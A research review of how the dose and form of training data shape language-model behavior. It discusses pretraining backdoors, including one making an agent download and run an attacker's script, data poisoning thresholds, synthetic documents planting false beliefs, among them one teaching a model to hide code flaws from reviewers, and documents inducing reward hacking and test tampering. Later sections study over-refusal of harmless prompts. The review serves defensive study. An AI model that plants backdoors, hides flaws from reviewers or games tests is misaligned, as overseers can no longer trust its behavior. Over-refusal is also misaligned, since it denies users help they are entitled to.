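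The number of examples needed can also fall as models grow. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. A 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23 poisoned examples to reliably reach a success rate of at least 90 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter model needed 15. The experiment used few random seeds, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop fits the suggestion that larger models compensate for dilution by learning more from each example.

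In pretraining, Hu and colleagues planted a much more demanding backdoor, which makes a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt included the malicious command. With a rare string as the trigger, a 4-billion-parameter model that had gone through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning produced these results:

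| Poisoned share of 100 billion tokens | Planted tokens | Tasks with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% |

The lowest dose was 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, and it had almost no effect. The model did sometimes produce the command with the trigger, and never without it on the same tasks. The higher rate at the lowest dose is probably noise, because each result comes from a single training run. The useful dose for this behavior is above 10 million tokens, at least in a model of this size. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the required dose would grow with the corpus.

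### Below a critical share, models learned almost nothing

Most of the evidence that percentage matters comes from research on how models learn facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies with five facts each, such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them into web text. They then tested whether the model could complete sentences about each person.

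A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 10 to 25 percent of its training text. Above 30 percent, its accuracy rose steadily. For a 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at shares of up to 30 percent and about 80 percent at a share of 40 percent. Gu and colleagues call the point where learning begins the critical mixing ratio, and found similar jumps in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

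If only the number of repetitions mattered, longer training would make up for a small share. But at a 20 percent share, the smaller model trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them. The larger model learned almost nothing after about 200 repetitions, although roughly 100 had been enough for 80 percent accuracy at a 40 percent share. Doubling the repetitions didn't make up for halving the share, which a constant-number rule can't explain.

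Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training favors whatever reduces its average loss most. Let M be the model's capacity. As models grow, their loss on web text falls roughly as A × M^(−α), where A and α are constants, so a little extra capacity spent on web text reduces the loss by an amount proportional to M^(−α−1). The benefit of storing a fact is proportional to f, the frequency with which the fact appears in the training text. The model should store the fact only when that benefit is greater, which gives a threshold:

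critical frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from using its spare capacity on web text, and rarer facts become worth storing. The team measured an exponent of 1.152 for how the threshold changed with model size, close to the 1.283 their theory predicted.

This result is more compatible with the constant number than it first appears. With an exponent of 1.152, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. If developers follow the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, its corpus is also ten times larger, so a fact must appear about 70 percent as many times. From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the required number would fall to roughly 63 percent of its starting value. Souly and colleagues tested doses of 100, 250 and 500 documents, so they could easily have missed a change that small.

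The two rules give different answers when the corpus grows but the model stays the same size. Under the capacity argument, the required number of appearances then rises in proportion to the corpus. Developers often train small models on far more data than the rule of thumb suggests, but Souly and colleagues tested only up to about 40 tokens per parameter.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each text. The inserted text made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each corpus. Models of the same size memorized the texts less well when trained on the larger corpus. Since the number of copies was the same, dilution by other text or forgetting between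 copies must have made the difference. In further runs where the texts appeared during only part of training, models could forget texts that did not reappear later.

These limits probably don't apply to a backdoor because it takes little capacity to store and is useful for prediction. The gibberish backdoor is one simple rule, and it improves the prediction of hundreds of tokens every time the trigger appears. A biography contains several arbitrary facts, each of which helps predict only a few tokens. But Gu and colleagues found a similar jump when a model had to learn to calculate the slope of a line from two points, so the threshold isn't limited to names and dates.

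The critical frequency applies to each fact, so a dataset's total share of training can be misleading. Keeping only 56.25 percent of the biographies, and filling the same share of training with them, raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to about 40 percent. Keeping 62.5 percent left it near zero. A developer who can include only a little text about many separate rules might therefore do better to cover fewer rules more often, if models learn rules the way they learn facts.

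### When each rule should hold

A simplified calculation helps explain why the two bodies of evidence disagree. Next-token training pushes a model toward the frequencies in its data. Suppose that in a certain kind of context, k planted examples show the desired behavior and m ordinary examples show something else. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, its loss is lowest when it gives the behavior a probability of

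k / (k + m)

For a rare trigger string, m is zero, so the best prediction is always the planted behavior, however large the rest of the corpus is. The model only needs enough examples to learn it. A roughly constant number of examples makes sense here, if the model has spare capacity and doesn't forget one example before seeing the next.

For a behavior without a trigger, m is usually above zero and grows with the corpus. If a corpus has 1 million passages in which someone asks for dangerous help and gets it, adding 1 million refusals brings the probability of refusing to one half. In a corpus ten times larger, with 10 million such passages, the same refusals bring it to only 9 percent. To restore the original effect, the developer would have to write ten times as many refusals or remove most of the competing passages. What matters is the refusals' share of text in similar contexts, which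 can differ greatly from their share of the whole corpus.

Real models can often distinguish the two groups, so the calculation is too pessimistic. Most of the competing passages would come from forums, articles and fiction, while the refusals would be in dialogue format. The format can act partly as a trigger, so a model might learn to refuse as an assistant while still continuing a forum thread with dangerous advice.

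Broad effects on text quality also seem to depend on share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed corrupted text into pretraining data and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on model size and training time. Each poisoned model had the same token budget as the clean model it was compared with, so a higher share also meant more corrupted tokens. The measurements therefore don't show that share is the better unit. The reason to expect it is that corrupted and clean text pull on the same parameters, and their shares set the strength of each pull. In the simplest version of the theory, the damage would grow with the square of ε. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so the real relationship is more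 complicated.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data strengthened a planted behavior, whereas both rules assume that it either weakens the behavior or leaves it alone. The team instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists, never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

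Longer training on the original lists did not have this effect, and training on twenty times as many of them without clean data produced German answers at most 4 percent of the time. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provided a contrast. When every example contains both the task and the name Michael, nothing in the data links German to the name rather than the task. Once the model also trains on the same task with other names, only the name Michael explains the difference. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data closely, and training still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

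This effect is probably more important in fine-tuning, or wherever one kind of dialogue dominates, because ordinary pretraining text already includes plenty of contrast for a rare trigger. *SilentCall* reports a related problem in which an agent's backdoor stopped depending on its trigger when there were too few benign examples. Similarly, if nearly all the dialogues in a pretraining corpus are refusals, a model may learn that assistants refuse every request. Adding ordinary questions with helpful answers would lower the share of refusals but make it clearer which requests call for one. A developer might therefore need a minimum number of refusals for the model to learn to refuse at all, and a suitable ratio of refusals to helpful answers for it to refuse the right requests.

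## Choosing between dialogues and written statements

A developer who wants a model to refuse certain requests can write dialogues in which an assistant refuses them, or use the same number of tokens for ordinary prose about the assistant, such as an article with the sentence "The assistant won't help anyone enter a home without permission, but it will explain how to find a locksmith." Hu and colleagues planted one backdoor in both forms, using the same amount of data for each, and the descriptions worked far better than the dialogues. Whether descriptions would also work better for refusals depends on why they work.

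### Acting on a description

Training on a statement about an assistant directly teaches a model only to write similar statements. To behave as described, the model has to apply what it learned from the statement when the prompt doesn't contain it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning.

A plausible explanation is that descriptions help predict other text. If a biography mentions that a politician gave all her speeches in French, a transcript of one of her speeches is probably in French. A model that has learned such connections could also use an article about an assistant to predict a transcript of the assistant's answers.

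In an early test reported in *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One chatbot answered in German, for example, and another replied to the name of a country with its calling code. The training data contained no examples of their answers. The team then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would.

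With 300 identical copies of each description, the model was right at most 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before training, and the team attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description, accuracy rose to 17 percent. Adding examples of other chatbots' answers, along with descriptions of those chatbots, improved accuracy further, but such examples didn't help without the rewording. The same number of tokens can therefore have a clear effect or none, depending on how varied the text is.

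Even the smallest models in the experiment learned to state what each chatbot did, but larger models were better at behaving that way. A developer who asks a model about its refusal policy could therefore get perfect answers even if the model doesn't follow it.

When the prompt mentioned only the company behind a chatbot, the model had to combine two documents, and the best accuracy fell to 9 percent. Documents about how a named assistant behaves may have little effect if the finished model doesn't connect that name with itself.

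### Synthetic document fine-tuning

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a general method. The researchers have a language model write many kinds of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, then train another model on them as if they were extra pretraining text. In most of their experiments, they used 40,000 documents to train Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had already been trained as an assistant. The claims ranged from false versions of recent news to absurdities, such as the claim that the results of arithmetic depend on location.

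They measured belief with four kinds of question:

- multiple-choice questions about details of the claim
- multiple-choice questions with both the true and the false version among the options
- open-ended questions on the topic
- questions that describe both versions at length and ask the model to reason about which is true

The models accepted all but the most implausible claims. The hardest test was asking them to choose between a false claim and the true one. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, Haiku used that law to solve physics problems, but it picked the correct inverse square law when the team showed it both and asked which was right.

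Another experiment showed the same split between judgment and conduct. Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that human reviewers skip any code below a certain comment, then instructed it to hide flaws in code. The model sometimes added the comment, even though it almost always recognized the claim as false when asked to consider it. Wang and colleagues use "belief" loosely, to mean behaving consistently with a claim in many contexts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, later examined how deep such beliefs go and found that synthetic documents often, but not always, produce beliefs that pass for genuine ones.

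Training on documents can change what a finished assistant does. But Wang and colleagues didn't repeat post-training before testing their models, so their results don't show whether the effect of a description in pretraining would last through post-training.

### The same dose in both forms

Hu and colleagues compared the two formats. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For the poisoned models, 0.1 percent of those tokens either described the planted behavior or showed it in dialogues. All models then went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The team used two triggers, A and B below, and trained every combination of model size, format and trigger with three random seeds, for 36 poisoned models in total. Models without planted text never produced the behavior.

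The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished model showed the behavior at least once in 32 tries. Each figure is the average of three runs, with the lowest and highest in parentheses.

| Model size | Trigger A, described | Trigger A, dialogues | Trigger B, described | Trigger B, dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.0 (0.0–0.1) |
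| 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 0.3 (0.0–0.9) | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) |
| 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 3.2 (1.4–5.9) | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 0.0 (0.0–0.1) |

For the largest model and trigger A, the weakest run with descriptions reached 87.9 percent, while the strongest run with dialogues reached only 5.9 percent, so chance variation between runs can't explain the gap. The other results with descriptions vary much more. At 0.6 billion parameters, one run had almost no effect and another reached 30.6 percent.

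Counting any success in 32 tries makes sense for an attacker, who needs only one. On a single try, the largest model showed the behavior 50.9 percent of the time after training on descriptions and 0.1 percent after training on dialogues. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each try, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)^32

For the dialogues, this gives about 3 percent, close to the measured 3.2. With trigger B, one of the 4-billion-parameter models trained on descriptions succeeded on 3.96 percent of single tries. The same calculation would give 73 percent, but the measured figure was 20.0 because the model's successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts. Developers need safety data to work on the first try and on nearly every prompt, so the single-try rate is more relevant to them. Even the best result here falls far short, because the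 behavior was absent about half the time.

The effect of descriptions increased with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models may also be better at acting on what they learned from descriptions, as Berglund and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but the trend is based on three fairly small model sizes.

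The team tested lower doses only with descriptions, and trained one model per dose. With trigger B, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 20.0 percent to about 1 percent when the dose was cut to a tenth or less. In other runs, they gave each model a corpus in proportion to its size. Planting 250 documents had no effect in any of the five runs that tried it, so even with descriptions, this behavior required far more than the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish.

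Results from single runs like these can be unreliable. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8 percent with 50,000 documents in 40 billion tokens. The three models of this size with the full 0.1 percent dose averaged only 4.0 percent for the same trigger, despite having about ten times as many documents. More planted text probably didn't weaken the backdoor that much, so much of the difference is likely chance.

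It is also unclear how the gap between the two forms depends on the dose. Nobody has found how much dialogue would match the 92.7 percent result for descriptions. It could be two or a thousand times the tested dose, so the results of 92.7 and 3.2 percent don't mean that descriptions are 29 times as efficient.

### Did later chats overwrite the dialogues?

Hu and colleagues offer "one possible explanation" for the gap. In their account, dialogues teach the model a pattern of response, which post-training chats overwrite by showing different responses in similar situations. Descriptions teach a belief about what the situation calls for. Ordinary chats don't contradict that belief, so the model can still act on it in a chat format that first appears in post-training.

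Overwriting does not seem to be the whole explanation, because it would have produced a strong effect in the base model that faded during SFT, and the measurements show no such decline. For the 4-billion-parameter model and trigger A, the rate after training on dialogues was 0.0 percent in the base model, 3.3 after SFT, 3.8 after DPO and 3.2 after reinforcement learning.

This isn't conclusive, because the team tested the base models in the final chat format, which those models hadn't learned yet. The models trained on dialogues may have picked up the pattern without being able to show it. But the models trained on descriptions were tested in the same unfamiliar format, and at 4 billion parameters they showed the behavior on 30.2 percent of prompts before any post-training. That average is very uncertain, because the three runs ranged from 1.3 to 85.0 percent. Among the smaller base models,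 those trained on descriptions also showed the behavior more often than those trained on dialogues (8.0 versus 0.0 percent, and 2.9 versus 0.3 percent). At least part of the gap seems to have existed before post-training could overwrite anything.

The models may instead have learned the behavior only within the formats of the planted dialogues, none of which matched the final format. The team could check this by testing the base models in one of those formats. If the behavior appeared there and disappeared during SFT, that would support the idea that SFT overwrote it. If it didn't appear there either, the dialogues had probably never taught it.

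The dialogues and descriptions also differed in more than form. The descriptions came in a wider range of styles, and the chatbot experiment showed how much variety can matter. The two sets had equal numbers of tokens, but one may have presented the behavior more often. These differences seem unlikely to account for a gap this large, but they could have contributed to it.

The claim that later chats do not change beliefs also has a problem. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied descriptions of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. This behavior needs no trigger. They wrote one set of documents in which Claude often reward hacks, totaling 149.9 million tokens, and another of 92.3 million tokens in which it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behavior.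 They trained base models on one set or the other, three times over.

In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent with the first set and fell to 3.5 percent with the second. After realistic post-training, the increase in the most harmful behaviors, such as tampering with the tests that grade the model's code, almost entirely disappeared. Some milder effects remained but were much weaker, especially after SFT, so later chats can apparently counteract descriptions too.

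The backdoor probably lasted better because it depends on a trigger. The ordinary chats used in post-training rarely include that trigger, so they provide no evidence against what the documents claim about it. A described disposition is more exposed to post-training, because the same chats include many examples of an assistant working honestly, which directly contradict documents about an assistant that cheats.

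Training that appears to erase a behavior may only suppress it. Hu, Wright and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking after SFT and trained them in an environment that rewarded cheating. The models that had earlier trained on documents about a cheating Claude became substantially more reward-seeking than the others. The team presents all of these results as preliminary.

Berglund and colleagues had found something similar in a smaller experiment, using reinforcement learning to reward a 7-billion-parameter model a little for positive film reviews and about ten times as much for answering in German. After 500 steps, a model trained on descriptions of the German-speaking chatbot answered in German 88 percent of the time. A model without those descriptions never found the larger reward. Descriptions can therefore influence what later training reinforces, even if tests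 beforehand show little effect.

### Why dialogues persisted in 2024

Zhang and colleagues planted only dialogues, and three of their four behaviors persisted. They used the same dose and amount of training text as Hu and colleagues, with models of similar size, and their dialogues didn't match the final chat format either. Something else must explain why the results differ.

One difference between the experiments is the complexity of the behavior. Almost any nonsense counted as gibberish, while the newer backdoor required one exact output in the right circumstances. Complying with harmful requests, the most demanding behavior that Zhang and colleagues tried to plant, also did not appear in coherent form. Complexity could explain why dialogues did worse in the newer experiment, but not why descriptions of the same behavior did so well.

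Post-training also differed. About half of Hu and colleagues' main SFT data, some 68,000 examples, covered the kind of task in which the planted behavior was supposed to appear, and the models trained on it five times. Zhang and colleagues used general conversations and safety data, which had little to do with most of the behaviors they had planted. This difference fits the overwriting explanation, except that gibberish survived SFT on data full of normal answers. Reinforcement learning, which was used only in the newer study, can't explain the low rate for dialogues, because that rate was already just 3.8 percent before that stage.

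The measures also differed in sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues' tests for preferences and prompt copying could detect slight shifts and partial matches, while Hu and colleagues counted only answers in which the model wrote out the planted output. If they had measured the probability of that output, they might have found that the dialogues had a small but lasting effect.

The complexity of the behaviors and the choice of measure probably explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. A good test would be to plant gibberish through dialogues and through written descriptions at equal doses. Dialogues already produce gibberish almost every time, so descriptions could at best match them and might well do worse. Descriptions may have an advantage only for behaviors that are hard to learn from examples in an unfamiliar format.

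### Choosing a form for refusals

Unlike a backdoor, refusals are usually taught in post-training too. If later chats overwrite whatever they contradict, refusal dialogues should fare much better than the planted dialogues did, because later chats mostly agree with them. If the problem is instead that behavior transfers poorly between formats, SFT could help by teaching refusals in the right format. Neither explanation predicts a gap as large as 92.7 to 3.2 percent for refusals. None of these experiments compared refusal dialogues with equal amounts of text describing refusals, and such a comparison may not exist yet.

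The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. Anthropic reported in 2026 that training on demonstrations of good behavior was often insufficient. Fictional stories about admirable AIs, and documents about the constitution describing how Claude should behave, improved its conduct on tests that looked nothing like the training text. So did simple conversations in which Claude advised a user on a difficult ethical situation. Since these conversations are dialogues, the format isn't necessarily the obstacle. It may matter more whether the text includes reasons why one action is better than another.

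*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) supports this with three small fine-tuning experiments, in which behavior transferred better when the training data included the reasons for it. One experiment tested whether a model trained to put its final answer in a box for mathematics would also do so elsewhere. That is very different from learning refusals in pretraining, but developers can include reasons in dialogues or written statements with little extra effort.

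For now, mixing dialogues and written statements seems more sensible than using either alone. Statements can give a general rule and its limits in a few sentences, while dialogues show what a refusal sounds like and can pair a harmful request with a similar but harmless one. The chatbot experiment gives some support for this, since examples of some chatbots' answers helped the model act on descriptions of other chatbots.

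The prose should vary in wording and in the order of information. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on a sentence giving a mayor's name and then the town was no more likely to produce the name when the sentence began with the town. Documents that always mention the assistant first and the forbidden request last may have a similar weakness, because the request comes first when the model is in use.

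A developer who can afford small pretraining runs could compare dialogues, descriptions and an equal mix of the two, keeping the number of tokens, the topics and the variety of the text the same. The developer should also train a model without any of this data, since post-training alone may produce nearly all the refusals. For each model, the developer should count refusals on the first try, because a model that can recite the policy may still not follow it.

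## How much instruction data changes a model's behavior

Developers add ordinary instruction data to pretraining mainly to raise benchmark scores, and they add far more of it than any attacker could plant. Experiments with this data show whether dialogues in pretraining still make a difference after all the models have had the same post-training. They are limited evidence about how much data is needed, because they mostly measure abilities, such as solving mathematics problems, rather than dispositions, and usually compare models trained with some instruction data to models trained with none.

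### Questions about some people, answers about others

In the most tightly controlled experiment, from *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They also wrote six questions and answers per person. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on all the biographies, mixed with the questions and answers for half of the people. The model answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half correctly, though none of those questions were in its training data. A larger model trained on more natural biographies, written by a language model, reached 77.7 percent.

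The timing of the questions made a big difference. When the model trained on the biographies first and on the same questions only in fine-tuning, its accuracy on the other half was 9.7 percent, even though it could recite the biographies almost perfectly. More parameters and more passes through the biographies did not solve the problem.

Allen-Zhu and Li traced this to how the model stored the facts. Each biography listed the details in a fixed order, so the model could predict an employer from the preceding details without linking the employer to the name. A question contains only the name, so fine-tuning had no such link to draw on. In the mixed run, the question-answer pairs changed how the model stored other text. It first learned the answers for the people in the questions, then connected those answers to their biographies, and only later extended this to everyone else.

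Question-answer text made up 80 percent of the training tokens. For the smaller model, that was about 3.1 billion of 3.9 billion tokens, all drawn from 300,000 distinct questions. This works out to about 10,000 tokens per question, which implies that each was repeated hundreds of times. The researchers varied the share and found that a higher one gave better accuracy, especially when the biographies had little variety. They note that the first Llama model took only 2 percent of its pretraining tokens from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Their result shows that question-answer data can change what a model does with unrelated documents, but it doesn't show that a small share would.

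Varying the biographies also produced the effect, without any question-answer data in pretraining. When pretraining included five differently worded biographies per person, with their sentences shuffled, the model reached 96.6 percent after fine-tuning on questions. Real web text already describes well-known facts in many ways, so instruction data probably adds less to a real corpus than it did in this experiment.

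### Comparisons of some with none

Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Pre-Training*, came closest to testing two doses in realistic text. They trained three versions of a 500-million-parameter model on the same number of tokens, about 100 billion:

- web text only
- web text with 0.2 billion tokens of existing instruction data, repeated four times, which is under 1 percent of the total
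- the same mix plus about 10 billion tokens of synthetic question-answer pairs, each attached to the web page it was about

The average scores across the nine reported benchmarks were 45.1, 44.4 and 46.6. The small dose lowered the average only because one yes-or-no benchmark dropped by more than 10 points, while the other eight rose by an average of half a point. So less than 1 percent instruction data did little, and about 10 percent helped slightly. But the synthetic pairs differed from the existing data in source and placement as well as amount, so the three scores don't isolate the effect of amount.

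Pretraining data can also have an effect that doesn't show in the base model's scores. On MMLU, where each question has four options, the model trained on web text alone scored 25.4 percent and the one with synthetic pairs 25.3, no better than guessing. When Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned both on instructions, the second model quickly moved ahead and stayed ahead. A developer who had tested only the base models would have concluded that the 10 billion tokens of synthetic pairs made no difference on this benchmark.

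In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect than Cheng and colleagues did. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, with either no reasoning data or 20 percent reasoning data, in the form of questions and worked answers. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the model pretrained without reasoning data averaged 37.9 percent on eight benchmarks, and the best model pretrained with it averaged 56.7 percent. Few studies of pretraining data track its effects through reinforcement learning, so this is useful evidence that an effect can last that long.

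Akter and colleagues conclude that more SFT can't make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining. Doubling the SFT data raised the average score of the model pretrained without reasoning data from 26.6 to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained with it. However, the other models had still seen much more reasoning data in total, because they had trained on 200 billion extra tokens of it. The doubling added 4.8 million examples, which would come to less than 160 billion tokens even if every one had filled the 32,000-token limit, and most were probably far shorter. The experiment shows that a modest increase in SFT was not enough, but it doesn't rule out that a larger increase could be.

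They kept the share at 20 percent but varied the data that filled it. One model's reasoning data came from a set of 1.2 million carefully chosen examples, each of which would have to account for about 167,000 tokens of training, so the examples were repeated many times. This model averaged 55.0 before post-training, compared with 52.7 for the untreated model. Using the same number of tokens from a much larger and more varied set raised the average to 64.1.

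Two more studies added or removed instruction data without testing amounts in between. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two runs that continued from the same partly trained model for 50,000 steps, one on natural text and the other with 7 percent instruction data. The instruction data added about 7 points on MMLU, though one of the eight scores in the comparison fell by more than 5. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which introduces an open pretraining dataset, compares models trained on 100 billion tokens with and without the dataset's instruction, reasoning and mathematics text. Removing that text cut accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, from 47 percent to 3, while removing the web text cut it only to 41. Since the mathematics was removed along with the instruction data, the drop to 3 percent isn't due to the dialogue format alone.

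| Study | Instruction or reasoning data | Measure | Without it | With it | Amount varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 500 million parameters | About 10% | Average of nine benchmarks, base model | 45.1 | 46.6 | One smaller mix, of different data |
| Akter and colleagues | 20% | Average of eight benchmarks, after SFT and reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 56.7 | No |
| *Index SLM Technical Report* | 7% of a late phase | MMLU, base model | About 7 points lower | About 7 points higher | No |
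| *MixtureVitae* | All of the dataset's instruction, reasoning and mathematics text | GSM8K | 3% | 47% | No |

None of these results identifies the smallest useful amount of instruction data, or the amount beyond which adding more stops helping. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) gives a much lower figure, citing other teams' work for the claim that about 1 percent instruction data in midtraining greatly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later. That is plausible, but without results for higher or lower percentages, it can't show that 1 percent is a threshold.

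It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects a change in ability. The Index SLM team ran its comparison partly because it suspected that instruction data inflates benchmark scores by making a model better at exams. Practice answering questions does help a model on such tests, but SFT gives every model that practice. The gap in the reasoning experiment remained after SFT, so practice with the format can't explain all of it.

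Pretraining data can probably have a lasting effect on abilities more easily than on preferences or habits, because post-training also rewards abilities but may ignore or discourage a particular preference or habit. Akter and colleagues' closest measure of a habit was how well models followed explicit instructions, such as a length limit. After SFT, the models pretrained with reasoning data averaged 51.5 percent on this test, compared with 44.0 percent for the model without it, a smaller gap than on science questions.

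### Assistant transcripts in web text

A corpus can contain dialogue data that nobody added on purpose. People have posted many chatbot conversations online since late 2022, and some include refusals. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane et al., 2024) reported that some base models decline harmful requests without any safety training. The models may have learned this from chatbot transcripts, though that is not established. If they did, this would be a natural experiment on the effect of a very small amount of dialogue data.

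There seems to be no reliable count of chatbot transcripts in a large pretraining corpus. As a hypothetical example, if one token in a million came from a chatbot conversation, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain 10 million such tokens, or 20,000 conversations of 500 tokens each. If 1 percent of those conversations were refusals, the model would have trained on 200 refusals. The real number is hard to find by filtering, because searching for stock phrases such as "as an AI language model" misses refusals worded differently and picks up articles that make fun of the phrase.

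Even an exact count would leave other explanations open:

- People refuse requests too. Forums, advice columns and novels are full of someone declining to help with something dangerous.
- Articles about chatbots describe them as refusing, and a model can learn to act on a description without any examples.
- Many developers now put instruction data into midtraining, as the Olmo team did, and that data can include refusals. A "base model" may therefore have had deliberate refusal training that its developer did not describe.

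Comparing older models with newer ones doesn't separate these causes, since newer models also differ in size, filtering and the rest of their data. A convincing test would pretrain two models that differ only in whether their corpus includes the transcripts, then repeat the training with known amounts added back to the corpus that lacked them.

Accidental refusals don't always have a strong effect. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, pretrained from scratch on roughly 40 billion tokens. After SFT on 291,223 general instruction examples, it refused only about 1 to 3 percent of harmful requests, so any refusals in its pretraining text had almost no visible effect. The model is small, though, and the large number of helpful answers in SFT may have hidden a weak tendency to refuse.

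### A few hundred refusals in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning requires little refusal data. The paper usually cited for this is Bianchi and colleagues' *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). According to Lu, Xu and colleagues' *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), it showed that making about 5 percent of the fine-tuning mix refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95 percent of harmful prompts.

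Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer base models, with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary instructions. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used even less data, with 256 refusals and 1,024 instructions. Menezes and colleagues used 1,539 refusals in a second round of fine-tuning, after the general one. All three groups also tested their models on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to blow up a balloon.

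| Experiment | Refusals | Other examples | Harmful prompts refused | Alarming but harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 7 and 8 billion parameters | 1,000 | 20,000 | Over 90% | Over 20% |
| Lu and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 1,000 | 20,000 | Over 75% | Over 20% |
| Kim and Kim, 8 billion parameters | 256 | 1,024 | 98% | About 60% |
| Menezes and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters | 1,539 | 1,980 | 97% | 9% |

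The rows are only roughly comparable, because the test prompts differ and Kim and Kim counted overly cautious answers as refusals. Still, the row with the fewest refusals in the training data shows the most over-refusal. The amount of refusal data is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

### Over-refusal depends on the rest of the mix

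Lu and colleagues offer an explanation for why the two kinds of refusal rise together. Suppose a model trains on refusing a harmful request x. The effect on its answer to another request x′ is roughly

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similarly the two requests depend on the model's parameters. If K is large, an update that makes the model refuse one request also makes it refuse the other. The team found that K was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, and that ordinary fine-tuning did not reduce it. Early in training, even a plain question about hurricanes had about a 10 percent chance of a refusal.

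This suggests that adding more refusals will not fix over-refusal and may make it worse. When Menezes and colleagues increased their refusals to 1,539 but kept the same 200 general examples, over-refusal almost doubled, to 50 percent. They then trained six models, each on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with harmless requests, and raised the share of general data from 10 percent in the first model to 60 percent in the last. This lowered the refusals' share of the mix from about 76 percent to 34 percent.

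| General data in the mix | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 32.4% |
| 30% | 100% | Not listed here |
| 40% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

Safety was already at its ceiling at the start of the scan, while over-refusal fell from 11 of the 34 harmless prompts to 2. The team recommends 40 percent general data, but that choice rests on very few prompts. The dip in safety at 50 percent comes from two harmful requests, and the rise in over-refusal at 60 percent from two harmless ones. Each mix was also tested with only one training run. The drop in over-refusal between 10 and 40 percent is large enough to take seriously, but there is too little data to identify the exact best mix.

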